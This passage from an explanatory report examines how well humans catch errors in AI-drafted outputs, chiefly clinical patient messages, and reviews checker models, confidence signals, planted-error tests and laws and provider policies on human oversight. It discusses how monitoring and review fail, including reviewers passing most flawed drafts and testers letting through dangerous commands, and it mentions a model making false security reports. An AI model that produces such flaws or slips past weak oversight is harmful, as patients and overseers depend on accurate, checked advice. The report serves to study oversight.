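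It also needs records that many organisations do not keep together:

| Record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The client's message and file as the worker saw them | A draft may be wrong only because of a detail in the file |
| Every draft, including those that workers ignored | Without the ignored drafts, nobody can count all the flawed ones |
| What the worker opened, chose and edited | Separates a correction from a draft that the worker never read |
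| The text that went out | Shows whether the flaw was still there |
| What the client did and what happened next | Shows whether the flaw caused harm |

For the first four, independent experts could judge a random sample of drafts, ideally without knowing what the worker had done with them, and then check whether each flaw they found was still in the sent text. An automatic comparison of the two texts is not enough, because the amount of editing doesn't show whether a flaw was removed. Changing "take ibuprofen" to "avoid ibuprofen" alters one word, while a new greeting and a kinder ending can alter twenty and leave the dangerous advice in place. The Dutch study used such a comparison and inferred that use was safe from the wide variation in how much clinicians changed the drafts.

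If 4 percent of drafts are flawed, the experts would need to read about 2,500 to find 100 flawed ones. If 13 of those 100 went out uncorrected, the confidence interval for the relay rate would run from about 8 to 21 percent, which is precise enough to be useful. If a good filter left only one flawed draft in 240, they would need to read 24,000 to find 100. A clinic could save work by having software pick out suspicious drafts about medicines or urgent symptoms, but the experts would still need to read a random sample of the rest to find flaws that software and clinicians both tend to miss.

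A few studies have part of what is needed. Hu and colleagues describe one with 42 patient messages, along with the AI's drafts, the clinicians' decisions and the final replies. These are the right records, but if 4 percent of drafts were flawed, the study would include only one or two flawed drafts.

Hospitals also have paired records from software that listens to an appointment and drafts the clinical note. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* compares these drafts with the notes that clinicians finalised. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians changed a median of 9 percent of the AI's words and left 15 percent of notes unedited. Individual physicians' averages for words changed ranged from 2 to 69 percent. The vendor supplied this measure for only 960 of 7,545 notes, so a hospital that wants such records may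 have to ask for them when it buys the product.

*For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes from speech, cites a fall in clinically significant errors from 63.6 percent in notes produced by speech recognition to 7.8 percent after human review. If these are shares of the same notes and the reviewers added no errors, about one in eight of the affected notes still had a significant error, far fewer than the two thirds in Biro's simulation. One likely reason is that a person checking a transcribed note can often compare it with a recording or their own memory, much like the staff at the power company. A nurse reading a draft about a drug has no original to compare it with. According to the review, omissions may be particularly hard to spot in notes too.

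The last record in the table, what happened to the client, is the hardest to get. A clinic can look for a second message, an emergency visit or a changed prescription, but a patient can buy ibuprofen without a prescription, and her kidneys may decline slowly. The clinic would usually have to ask her whether she took it, and should do so soon after an expert finds the flaw, since she may still be taking the tablets.

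## Tests of measures that help reviewers catch errors

A clinic whose nurses pass on 70 percent of flawed drafts can try to lower that figure before it decides how strict the filter should be. If a better screen or routine halved the relay rate, the permitted ratio would double. But measures that make people wary of bad suggestions can also make them wary of good ones. For answers that are right or wrong, a measure helps overall only if:

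share of suggestions that are wrong × accuracy gained after wrong ones > share that are right × accuracy lost after right ones

Gosciak and colleagues found that the chatbot piloted in Los Angeles answered 85 percent of their questions correctly. At that rate, a measure that raised caseworkers' accuracy by 20 points when the chatbot was wrong would still lower their overall accuracy if it reduced their accuracy by more than 3.5 points when the chatbot was right. A nurse who rejects a good draft usually loses only time, so a clinic can accept more unnecessary rejections.

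### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Reviewers who settle on their own answer before seeing the AI's can compare the two. Psychologists call this kind of step a cognitive forcing function because it makes people think before they accept a suggestion. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve the same purpose.

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), people looked for the main source of carbohydrates in a meal and chose a replacement, with help from a simulated AI that was right 75 percent of the time. Some saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others used designs that delayed the suggestion, for example until they had made their own choice. Among participants who enjoy effortful thinking, the delay reduced the share who followed a wrong suggestion about the ingredient from 77 to 57 percent. Among the rest, the share fell from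 50 to 37 percent, a drop that could be due to chance.

Lowering the relay rate from 77 to 57 percent raises the permitted ratio from 1.3 to about 1.8. However, overall accuracy did not improve, so participants presumably did slightly worse when the AI was right. They also found these designs more complex. When the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so if an employer lets staff choose their favourite design, they may choose the one that helps them catch the fewest errors.

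People who make a decision before seeing the AI's answer may change it afterward. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) had 150 lay people in Spain judge three criminal cases from witness statements. The screen imitated RisCanvi, software that predicts whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials can confirm or modify RisCanvi's rating, and they disagree with it only 3.2 percent of the time. In the experiment, the AI rated each defendant's probability of guilt and was wrong in the third case.

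Of the 74 people who judged that case before seeing the AI's rating, 49 (66 percent) were right. After they saw the AI's wrong rating, 32 (43 percent) were right. In the group that saw the AI's rating first, 34 percent were right after seeing it, which was not significantly different from the 43 percent. Few people in either group adopted the AI's rating outright. Most of those who got the case wrong chose "medium", halfway between the rating the evidence supported and the AI's rating. A nurse could compromise in the same way by keeping the ibuprofen and lowering the dose, which would still be a mistake for a patient with bad kidneys.

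Results for professionals are no more encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing measures failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on psychiatric judgements of violence risk. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) had 70 US physicians work through difficult written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85 percent, and those who first answered on their own and then revised scored 82 percent. That difference could be due to chance, but the AI-first group scored significantly higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, by 8.9 points.

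One possible reason is that the AI copied the physicians. Those who answered first pasted their answers into the tool, which had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering them. In 48 percent of the cases checked, all three of the physician's diagnoses appeared in the AI's supposedly independent analysis, compared with 3 percent when the AI had not seen a physician's answers. A portal can avoid this by producing the draft before the nurse writes anything and hiding it until she has recorded her own answer.

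Answering first took physicians 57 seconds longer per case, or 92 seconds longer excluding participants who had not followed the instructions. This delay was manageable because a case took more than ten minutes. At the Dutch hospital, replies that started from a draft took only four seconds less than those written from scratch, so even a ten-second pause would outweigh the time saved. A clinic could limit the pause to messages about medicines or urgent symptoms. *To Trust or to Think* similarly proposes using the most effective forcing measures only where they are likely to improve the decision substantially.

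### Confidence signals

Reviewers can use a confidence signal to decide which suggestions to check more carefully. The registered protocol of *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a test of such a signal by Qazi's team in Pakistan. As in the team's first trial, physicians with AI training had about 75 minutes for six written cases. This time, both groups could read the same ChatGPT recommendations, three of which contained serious errors, but only the treatment group saw the signal.

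The other group received a nudge, a change to the screen that steers people without restricting their choices. At the top, it gave ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, as a reminder that the model makes mistakes. Below this, a coloured light appeared with each recommendation. To set the colour, three models from different companies each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the software took the average:

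| Light | Average confidence of the three models |
|---|---|
| Red | Below ChatGPT's usual accuracy |
| Orange | Above its usual accuracy but below 100% |
| Green | 100% |

For example, if ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 90 percent, ratings of 95, 80 and 70 would average about 82 and turn the light red. A green light required complete confidence from all three models, and even then a standard safety warning stayed on the screen.

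The protocol called for 50 physicians, and 72 took part. According to the trial's abstract, physicians who received the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the nudge made no difference on the three sound cases, it added about 15 points on the flawed ones. In the team's first trial, wrong advice lowered the average score of physicians with AI training by 14 points after adjustment, so the nudge's 7.6-point gain may recover about half of that loss. This comparison is rough because the two trials used different physicians and versions of ChatGPT.

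This is the best evidence so far that a change to the screen can help clinicians resist wrong advice from a language model. But the trial can't separate the effects of the light and the accuracy figure. The three models may also be better at detecting errors that a researcher has inserted than errors they would have made themselves.

Red lights would also be much less reliable in ordinary work. Suppose the light turns red for 80 percent of flawed drafts and 10 percent of sound ones. When half the recommendations are flawed, as in the trial, eight in nine red lights are correct. In the clinic with the strict filter, where 40 of 9,640 drafts are flawed, the light turns red for 32 flawed drafts and 960 sound ones. Only one in 31 red lights is correct, and nurses might soon learn to ignore them. A looser filter would make red lights correct more often, but only because it would let more flawed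 drafts through.

### Quoted sources

Sources can help reviewers reject wrong answers without making them distrust right ones. In the first study in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 16 people answered questions with ChatGPT. One question was about a Go board with one grain of rice on the first square and twice as many on each square as on the one before. ChatGPT got the size of the board wrong, and a participant who had accepted its answer noticed the error after checking the sources. Participants answered correctly despite a wrong answer from ChatGPT 11 times, and in seven of those cases they had checked sources.

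The researchers then ran a larger, preregistered experiment in which each person answered eight yes-or-no questions with an AI that was wrong on four. Half of the AI's answers came with links. The links made people rely less on wrong answers and more on right ones.

But sources can also mislead reviewers. In Chanda's study, dermatology physicians mostly gave up their own correct answer when a source seemed to support the model's wrong one. Software could reduce this risk by checking whether the source supports the draft before showing it. This would keep the automatic fact check that a provider might otherwise drop when a person relays the output.

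Quoting sources also does little to help reviewers catch omissions. Suppose a draft recommends ibuprofen to a patient with kidney disease and quotes a guideline on knee pain. The quotation may be accurate and relevant, but it doesn't mention her kidneys. The tool would also have to quote the diagnosis from her chart, and a tool able to identify that diagnosis as relevant could probably have avoided the mistake.

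Reviewers also have to be willing to check. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task alone. Showing one line from the patient's chart beside the draft meets that condition, but linking to a 40-page guideline doesn't.

### Training and planted errors

The evidence that training helps reviewers catch errors is mixed. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a randomised trial in which mental health professionals who learned about common thinking errors made fewer diagnostic mistakes in written cases. In another study, training in cognitive forcing did not reduce medical students' errors. Neither study involved AI, and the physicians in Qazi's first trial followed wrong advice despite 20 hours of AI training. Completion of a training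 course is therefore a poor reason to loosen a filter.

The software would test nurses on the job by occasionally putting a known mistake into a draft. If a nurse tried to send the draft, the software would stop it from reaching the patient, show her the mistake and give her the correct version. She would then get the immediate feedback that reviewers usually lack.

Planted errors might also keep nurses alert. If one draft in 240 is flawed and the clinic plants an error in one of every 100, nurses see a flaw in about one draft in 70. However, no published trial appears to have tested whether this helps reviewers catch more real errors. Nurses could learn to recognise the planted errors, or become careless because they expect the software to stop any bad message.

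Planting errors is more clearly useful for measurement. If nurses missed 30 of 100 planted errors, the confidence interval for the relay rate would run from about 22 to 40 percent. Experts would have to read thousands of drafts to find as many natural errors. ThinkTech's *Overreliance on AI* warns that reviewers who know about a test may behave differently, and that blind checks are more reliable but harder to carry out. The clinic could tell nurses that it plants errors without saying when. It would also have to plant subtle errors and omissions, because the relay rate for misspelt drug names is a poor guide to how often nurses would pass on a draft that misses a blood clot.

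### A second model that checks the draft

A checking model doesn't get tired and can read every draft before the nurse does. Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, built one from Stanford's records. They first worked out a list of 59 kinds of error, from a wrong name in the greeting to a missed emergency. The checker then handles each draft in four steps:

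1. It turns the patient's message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and looks for past messages with similar numbers. It searches only messages to the same physician, department and specialty.
2. It retrieves up to five of the most similar messages, along with the replies that clinicians wrote.
3. A language model reads these examples with the new message, the draft and information from the chart. It decides whether the draft contains an error and explains why.
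4. If it finds an error, the model picks the matching kinds from the list and states how confident it is.

The past replies show how the clinic usually handles a problem, information that isn't available to a general model. Chen and colleagues measured the value of these replies by running the checker on 100 drafts with and without them. A physician who reviewed the same drafts found 102 errors.

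| | Without past replies | With past replies |
|---|---|---|
| Errors that matched the physician's | 30 | 59 |
| Errors missed | 72 | 43 |
| Errors reported that the physician did not find | 102 | 75 |
| Share of the physician's errors found (sensitivity) | 29% | 58% |
| Share of reported errors that were correct (precision) | 23% | 44% |
| F1 score, which combines the two shares | 0.256 | 0.500 |

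Giving the checker past replies doubled the number of errors it found and reduced false alarms, but it still missed two errors in five. It flagged 36 drafts, while the physician found errors in 57, so it missed at least 21 drafts with errors. It might do worse in ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately took half of the sample from drafts that an automatic check had flagged, whereas the checker flagged only a fifth of a larger set of 1,570. If the unflagged drafts in the sample were typical, the checker would catch at most about 43 percent of drafts with errors. Many of the errors were probably minor, and a single physician decided what counted as an error.

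A weak checker can still help. If it blocks 43 percent of flawed drafts and nurses relay 70 percent of the rest, about 40 percent of flawed drafts reach patients, compared with 70 percent without the checker. The checker and the nurse may also miss different errors. The checker often missed breaches of the clinic's own procedures, some of which were unwritten, but an experienced nurse would know those procedures.

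Chen and colleagues also compared drafts that clinicians used with drafts they ignored. The checker found an average of 0.27 errors in the 132 used drafts and 0.69 in the 1,438 others. Clinicians therefore seem to avoid many bad drafts, particularly those that don't fully answer the patient or that contain another patient's data. Missed emergencies were 1.1 percentage points more common in the used drafts. This fits the worry that subtle flaws get past clinicians, but the difference amounts to one or two drafts at most.

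The researchers did not test the checker with clinicians at work, so its effect on what they send is unknown. Its false alarms would also take up some of the nurses' time, just as false alarms from AI code reviewers take up programmers' time.

### Blocking, warning or showing only the sources

Once a checker suspects a draft, the clinic has to decide what the nurse sees. No published experiment appears to have compared these three options in one tool:

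| Option | What the nurse sees for the ibuprofen draft | Closest test |
|---|---|---|
| Block the draft | The patient's message and an empty reply box | Caseworkers answered with no suggestion or with a wrong one |
| Show it with a specific warning | The draft, marked "this patient has chronic kidney disease" | Developers received a warning that the AI's advice was insecure |
| Show only the sources | The diagnosis from the chart and a guideline on painkillers, but no draft | Designs that hold back the AI's answer for a while |

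Blocking is the safest option for the flaws a checker detects, and in patient messaging it may take little extra time. If the checker flagged 100 drafts and half of them were really flawed, writing all 100 replies from scratch would take about seven minutes longer in total at the Dutch hospital's speeds, or 40 minutes longer at those of the New York health system. The true extra time may be higher, because clinicians in both places chose when to use a draft. Nurses would also have to do the mental work that drafts spare them, and some would make mistakes of their own.

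Blocking an AI's suggestions does more harm when the worker would struggle without them. By the thresholds from Gosciak's experiment, a checker that is right half the time when it flags a suggestion would be accurate enough for easy questions, but on hard ones it would block too many suggestions that help caseworkers.

A warning works only if the nurse acts on it. If nurses disregarded warnings as often as the developers who were told that the AI's advice was insecure (32 percent), 16 of the 50 flawed drafts would still be sent. Nurses might heed a warning about kidney disease more often, since they could confirm the disease in seconds and know how serious it is. The coloured light in Qazi's second trial is less specific, because it signals caution without identifying the problem.

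Showing only the sources would prevent the nurse from copying a fluent mistake while sparing her some of the searching. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) describes similar "forcing" designs, in which people see explanatory information before the AI's decision. But the explanation still supports the AI's conclusion, so it can point people towards the same mistake. *AI Watchdog* also cites a study in which people relied less on wrong answers when they saw part of the AI's solution than when they saw no explanation, and least when they saw the complete solution. Hiding the draft may therefore remove details that would have revealed the error.

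A clinic could block a draft or warn the nurse, depending on the kind of flaw. It could block a draft that recommends a drug the patient must not take, because the nurse has little use for such a draft. A specific warning makes more sense for a possible omission, such as the chest pain in the refill request, because the rest of the draft may be fine and the nurse only has to add what is missing.

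### Holding back advice until a physician approves it

Google DeepMind tested a system that uses different safeguards for the patient and the physician. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett et al., 2025) describes guardrailed AMIE, an adaptation of AMIE, Google's research system for medical conversations. Guardrailed AMIE asks patients about their symptoms and history by text but must not give them a diagnosis or recommend tests or treatment for their particular case. A second AI agent checks each message for such advice and can rewrite it up to three times before the patient sees it.

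After the conversation, the system writes a medical note with likely diagnoses and a plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A physician sees both beside the full transcript and can edit them, approve the message or ask for a follow-up consultation. The patient receives individual advice only after the physician approves it. The system therefore has a strict topic filter on what it tells the patient directly and a much looser one on what it sends through the physician.

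The researchers tested the AI with actors who played patients in 60 scenarios. For comparison, early-career physicians and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants interviewed the same actors under the same restrictions. More experienced physicians, who did not know whether a person or the AI had done the interview, reviewed all the notes. Independent physicians then rated the results.

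| | Guardrailed AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Correct leading diagnosis | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Messages approved, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Cases where edits did not improve the diagnoses | 93.3% | 83.3% | 80.0% |

The restriction mostly held. Raters found possible individual advice in a tenth of AMIE's interviews, but no definite cases. One borderline example was a suggestion to keep a more detailed log of blood pressure readings.

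The reviewing physicians saw a clinically significant reason to edit about 40 percent of the sections, most often the plan. They added tests, told patients to seek more urgent care, shortened AMIE's long notes and removed invented details. Yet their edits improved AMIE's diagnoses in only four of the 60 cases and made them worse in 13. The independent raters considered the final decision appropriate in only half of AMIE's cases, and their most common complaint was that the physician had not edited the notes properly.

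Some of this may be disagreement about what a note is for. A rater who wants a complete record may mark down a physician who deletes the reasoning behind a diagnosis to save the next reader time. The physicians were also new to this way of working, and nobody's health depended on the result. They did consistently correct invented details, which they could check against the transcript. But they couldn't tell from the transcript whether a diagnosis was right, so they had to rely on their own judgement against a system that was usually right.

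Review took physicians about 40 percent less time than a complete text consultation had taken in an earlier study, though they found it demanding. The arrangement may save time and produce good plans, but most of the quality seems to come from AMIE, so the physicians' edits don't give a provider a reason to remove automatic checks on the plans. The researchers did not plant errors in the plans, so the trial can't show how many dangerous ones physicians would stop.

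## What laws, providers' policies and courts require

The physicians who reviewed AMIE's plans seldom improved its diagnoses. Yet some laws and company policies relax a rule once a professional has approved an AI's output, which makes sense only if reviewers remove enough errors. Rules that require a professional's approval depend on this just as much.

### Medical advice software in the United States

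The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. A company may have to give the FDA evidence that a device is safe and effective before selling it. In 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act excluded some software that advises health professionals from the legal definition of a device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets that exclusion. The guidance is not binding, but it shows companies which products the FDA intends to pursue.

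Software falls outside the definition only if it meets all four criteria, which Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) transcribes in full:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
2. It works with medical information, such as diagnoses, single test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
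4. It lets the professional review the basis for its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

Software that gives such recommendations to patients or their carers is a device. A chatbot that tells the kidney patient which painkiller to take would count as one, although the FDA chooses not to enforce the rules for some low-risk software. A tool that shows her nurse several painkillers, the patient's diagnoses and the relevant guideline might not count.

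Drafted replies are harder to classify because a draft often recommends a single treatment. Under its 2022 guidance, the FDA expected a list of options. According to the law firm Covington, the FDA now tolerates a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate, but does not explain how a developer should decide when that is the case. Knee pain has several treatments, so a draft that names only ibuprofen might not qualify for this exception. Covington also says the FDA has not settled how it will treat generative tools such as medical chatbots for clinicians.

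Software that only warns a professional that a drug doesn't suit the patient's disease is not a medical device if it meets the other criteria. The nurse could therefore use the check most likely to catch the ibuprofen mistake without the FDA having reviewed it.

In an August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA said that software for patients may be riskier than software for professionals because patients may not know enough to recognise a wrong output (reported in Applied Clinical Trials, *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026). The evidence supports this, but the difference may be small. Based on figures from Shekar's and Biro's experiments, a filter for physicians could let through only about 1.3 times as many flaws as one for patients. The legal difference is much larger, since software for patients may need evidence before it goes on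 sale, while software for professionals needs none.

### Time to review the advice

The FDA advises developers to explain what their software is for, what information it needs and how they tested it, so that professionals can review the basis for a recommendation. The software should also show what is known and unknown about the patient, including missing data. For the patient whose kidney disease was never recorded in her chart, a note that the chart contains no recent kidney test might prompt the nurse to ask about her kidneys. The nurse would get no such prompt if the chart looked complete.

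These recommendations concern what a professional can check. The FDA says some developers may need to test usability, but it does not ask them to count the errors that professionals catch. The physicians in Chanda's study had sources to check, but some of those sources misled them. A tool could therefore meet the FDA's criteria and still have a high relay rate.

The FDA does take automation bias into account when a decision is urgent. It reasons that the bias increases because the professional doesn't have time to consider other information. Software for time-critical decisions therefore fails the independent-review criterion and counts as a device, even if only professionals use it. The guidance contains several pairs of similar tools on either side of the line:

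| Software the FDA leaves alone if it meets the other conditions | Similar software that it regulates | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts a patient's risk of future heart problems | Predicts the risk for the next 24 hours | Too little time to review |
| Recommends care for chronic low back pain | Recommends care for acute back pain after an injury | Too little time to review |
| Summarises a radiologist's written findings and suggests a diagnosis | Produces the findings from the image itself | Analyses a medical image |
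| Ranks cancer drugs and supplies the full studies | Ranks depression treatments without the full studies | The professional cannot check the basis |

But a professional can also be short of time when the patient's condition isn't urgent. The specialists in China, for example, read PreA's report for an average of 15 seconds. In its examples of acceptable tools, the FDA simply notes that the professional "is expected to have sufficient time and training". A clinic could make that untrue by doubling its nurses' workload, without changing the software.

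An urgent message may also look routine, as with the refill request that mentions chest pain. Covington points out that the FDA has not defined "time-critical", so a developer may not know how to classify an inbox with both routine requests and emergencies.

Having enough time also doesn't guarantee a good review. The physicians in Qazi's study had more than twelve minutes per case and still followed wrong advice. The FDA is probably right to be stricter about urgent decisions, but that distinction is weak evidence that people review other decisions reliably.

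The FDA's August discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, is not guidance and changes no policy, but it could eventually lead to rules based on better measurements. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes a grid that rates software by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain would rank high even though the software only provides information. Adding "talk to your doctor" would not make the advice count as less directive.

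The FDA is also considering tests that would penalise software for refusing too often as well as for answering unsafely. After a product goes on sale, independent clinicians could review a sample of its real inputs and outputs. If they also saw what the nurse sent, they could calculate her relay rate. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices through FDA review, strongly favours more of this monitoring in exchange for less evidence before sale. That exchange would be risky for the relayed route unless the monitoring covered the messages that reach patients, because a sample of drafts alone doesn't show which errors nurses correct.

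Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA's paper does not settle which generative tools count as devices. Some drafting tools may therefore not be subject to these tests.

### California's exemption for reviewed messages

Under California's AB 3030, a clinic that uses generative AI to write to patients about their health must include a disclaimer that AI generated the message and explain how to reach a person. The law has applied since January 1, 2025, according to BCLP's *California turns to the use of AI in healthcare*. The disclaimer goes at the beginning of a letter or email and stays visible throughout an online chat. Messages about appointments or bills don't need one.

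In *California AB 3030*, Wrigley quotes an exemption from AI labelling for messages "read and reviewed by a human licensed or certified health care provider". A licensed nurse who had reviewed a chatbot's advice about ibuprofen could therefore send it without mentioning AI, but the advice would need a label if the chatbot sent it directly.

The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2024) records that legislators added this exemption in June 2024. It also describes a disclaimer telling patients that AI generated the message and a human reviewed it, but this disclaimer probably comes from an earlier version of the bill.

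The earlier experiments allow a rough estimate of what patients lose through the exemption. Suppose 100 flawed drafts get past a clinic's filter. Landrum's ratings suggest that patients might act on about 79 percent of flawed advice from a nurse and 74 percent from an AI. If they trust a nurse who discloses her use of AI no more than AI alone, the results are:

| How the clinic handles the drafts | Flawed drafts that reach patients | Flawed drafts that patients act on |
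|---|---|---|
| No review, with a disclaimer | 100 | 74 |
| Review at Biro's relay rate, with a disclaimer | 67 | 49 |
| Review at Biro's relay rate, no disclaimer | 67 | 53 |
| A quick skim that misses 95 percent of flaws, no disclaimer | 95 | 75 |

Dropping the disclaimer after a real review does little harm in this example. Patients act on about four more flawed messages without it, but the review prevents many more than four. Patients may also be more willing to follow good advice when the message doesn't mention AI. But if nurses miss more than about 94 percent of flaws, a reviewed message without a disclaimer does more harm than an unreviewed message with one. The exact threshold is uncertain because the ratings come from advice to a fictional patient.

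AB 3030 does not define "read and reviewed", so a nurse who opens a draft for two seconds before sending it could claim the exemption as easily as one who checks it against the chart. Wrigley lists civil penalties of up to $25,000 per violation for licensed facilities, but a patient who gets an unlabelled message cannot tell that the nurse barely read it. The clinic might be able to tell from its logs, although time spent on a message is a poor measure of how carefully someone reads it.

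### Human oversight in European law

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk, including many used to judge whether someone can get credit, public benefits or a job. Under Article 14, the company that makes such a system must design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output and override it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

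Awareness doesn't seem to be enough, since the physicians in Qazi's study had taken a course on evaluating AI output. More promisingly, the Act also requires organisations that use a high-risk system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Authority and support would help the nurse who has no say over the filter or how many messages she must answer, but the Act doesn't set a maximum workload or relay rate.

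When an AI system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, the Act generally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. If each person wrongly confirms 70 percent of false matches and their mistakes are independent, 49 percent get past both. The second check helps less if both people miss the same subtle errors, and it doesn't help at all if the second person just trusts the first.

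The Act also exempts some systems on its high-risk list if they only do preparatory work or otherwise don't materially influence a decision. The distinction is reasonable in principle, but it is hard to judge a system's influence from its place in the workflow. In the experiment with invented cancer patients, the oncologists' edited replies stayed close to the AI's drafts, even though the drafts were only a starting point.

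Under the Act as adopted in 2024, most high-risk rules would apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a delay until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit and benefits, and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products. An organisation therefore has to check the date for its own system before assuming that Article 14 already protects the people affected.

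EU data protection law has a stricter test of whether a human really makes the decision. With some exceptions, people have a right not to be subject to decisions that significantly affect them and are based solely on automated processing. In one case, a bank refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice still applied the right to SCHUFA.

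The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to grant the loan. Otherwise, the applicant might not get an explanation from either company, because the bank often doesn't know how SCHUFA calculated the score, and SCHUFA could refuse to explain it on the ground that it hadn't decided anything. Producing the score can therefore count as an automated decision even if a bank employee formally approves each refusal.

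The test in this ruling is what the intermediary does with the output, which is an advantage over rules that only require her to be present. But how strongly a bank relies on a score doesn't measure how many errors its staff catch. The caseworkers in Gosciak's study departed from the chatbot's answer about a fifth of the time, and did so about as often when it was right as when it was wrong. A bank that overrides scores at random would likewise look more independent without making better decisions.

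### What AI companies require of their customers

AI companies also set rules for the businesses that build on their models. Anthropic's previous usage policy took effect on September 15, 2025, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy*. That update limited the requirements for high-risk uses, such as human oversight of legal and financial applications, to consumer-facing outputs, according to Neowin's *Anthropic updates policy to tackle new agentic AI risks*. The requirements therefore appeared not to cover a tool that showed its suggestions only to a benefits caseworker.

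Anthropic announced a new version of its *Usage Policy* on October 8, 2026, and it took effect on November 12. The rules on high-risk recommendations now cover anyone who uses Anthropic's models to make one, and are no longer limited to consumer-facing outputs. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the changes as clarifications, but removing this limit could affect many tools whose output a person passes on to the end user. The policy lists eleven high-risk areas, including medicine, law, credit, employment and public benefits. Journalism is no longer on the list, as Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*.

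If a clinic's tool uses Anthropic's model to recommend ibuprofen to a particular patient, Anthropic's policy now requires a qualified person to "meaningfully review" the recommendation before the patient gets it. That person needs the training or experience to evaluate it, any licence the law requires, and the authority to change it. The clinic must also tell the patient that AI helped produce the advice. A Californian clinic could therefore leave out AB 3030's disclaimer but would still have to make this disclosure.

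Giving the reviewer authority to change the advice is better than asking for a signature. But a qualified reviewer may still miss an error, and the policy does not define meaningful review or require anyone to measure it. The policy also makes the reviewer responsible for the accuracy of the result. If a clinic gives her too little time, she could become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, blamed for a system she doesn't control.

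One of several exemptions that matter when a person relays an AI's output covers internal drafting, research and analysis that is not the final recommendation. If a nurse uses a draft as background and writes her own advice, the draft may be exempt, but if she sends it unchanged, it becomes the final recommendation and the requirements apply. The clinic can't know in advance which she will do, so it would be safest to apply the requirements to every draft that a nurse could send.

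Another exemption lets a business act without human review, where the law allows, on some decisions that wholly favour the person concerned, such as paying an insurance claim or granting a public benefit. A partial approval or a reduced amount doesn't qualify. The experiments offer some support for this exemption. Gosciak's caseworkers rejected about one correct suggestion in five, and if reviewers treated approvals the same way, compulsory review would deny some people benefits they should have received. A mistake in someone's favour can still hurt them. For example, a household that gets too much SNAP money may have to repay it, even if the agency made the mistake.

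Anthropic's policy also requires that equipment controlled by its models have limits the model cannot override, such as a maximum drug dose, if the equipment could hurt someone. The policy drops this requirement for commands that a qualified person reviews before the equipment carries them out. This exception seems too generous, because human testers in Anthropic's own experiment let through 86 percent of dangerous computer commands. A fixed dose limit works even when the reviewer is tired, and it rarely blocks anything she needs. The law may still require such a limit.

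Anthropic prohibits customers from using its models to make or suggest criminal justice decisions, such as those about arrest, sentencing or early release, even if an official makes the final decision. The ban applies equally whether the output goes directly to the end user or a human passes it on.

OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibit tailored advice that requires a licence, such as medical or legal advice, "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". They also prohibit automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review. "Appropriate involvement" can be read more loosely than Anthropic's requirement to review each recommendation before delivery. A clinic might argue that a physician who designed the chatbot's instructions was appropriately involved, although that physician could not have caught the ibuprofen mistake in one patient's reply.

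### Access for verified professionals

Some providers loosen filters for people whose identity or employer they have checked. Eligible users can apply for adjusted safeguards through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program and Life Sciences Verification Program. These programs help with dual-use content, which has both legitimate and harmful uses. For example, a security researcher may need to know how an attack works in order to stop it.

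In November 2026, Anthropic extended this approach to its model releases. Its announcement *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* describes two versions of the same underlying model. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

These programmes address whether a user would misuse the output. They don't show whether the user would notice a mistake in it. Verifying that curl's developers had good intentions, for example, would not have made the Mythos model's false reports of security flaws any more accurate. The two kinds of trust need different evidence and justify relaxing different filters:

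| | Trust in a user's purpose | Trust in a reviewer's attention |
|---|---|---|
| What the provider wants to know | Whether she would misuse the content | Whether she would catch a flaw |
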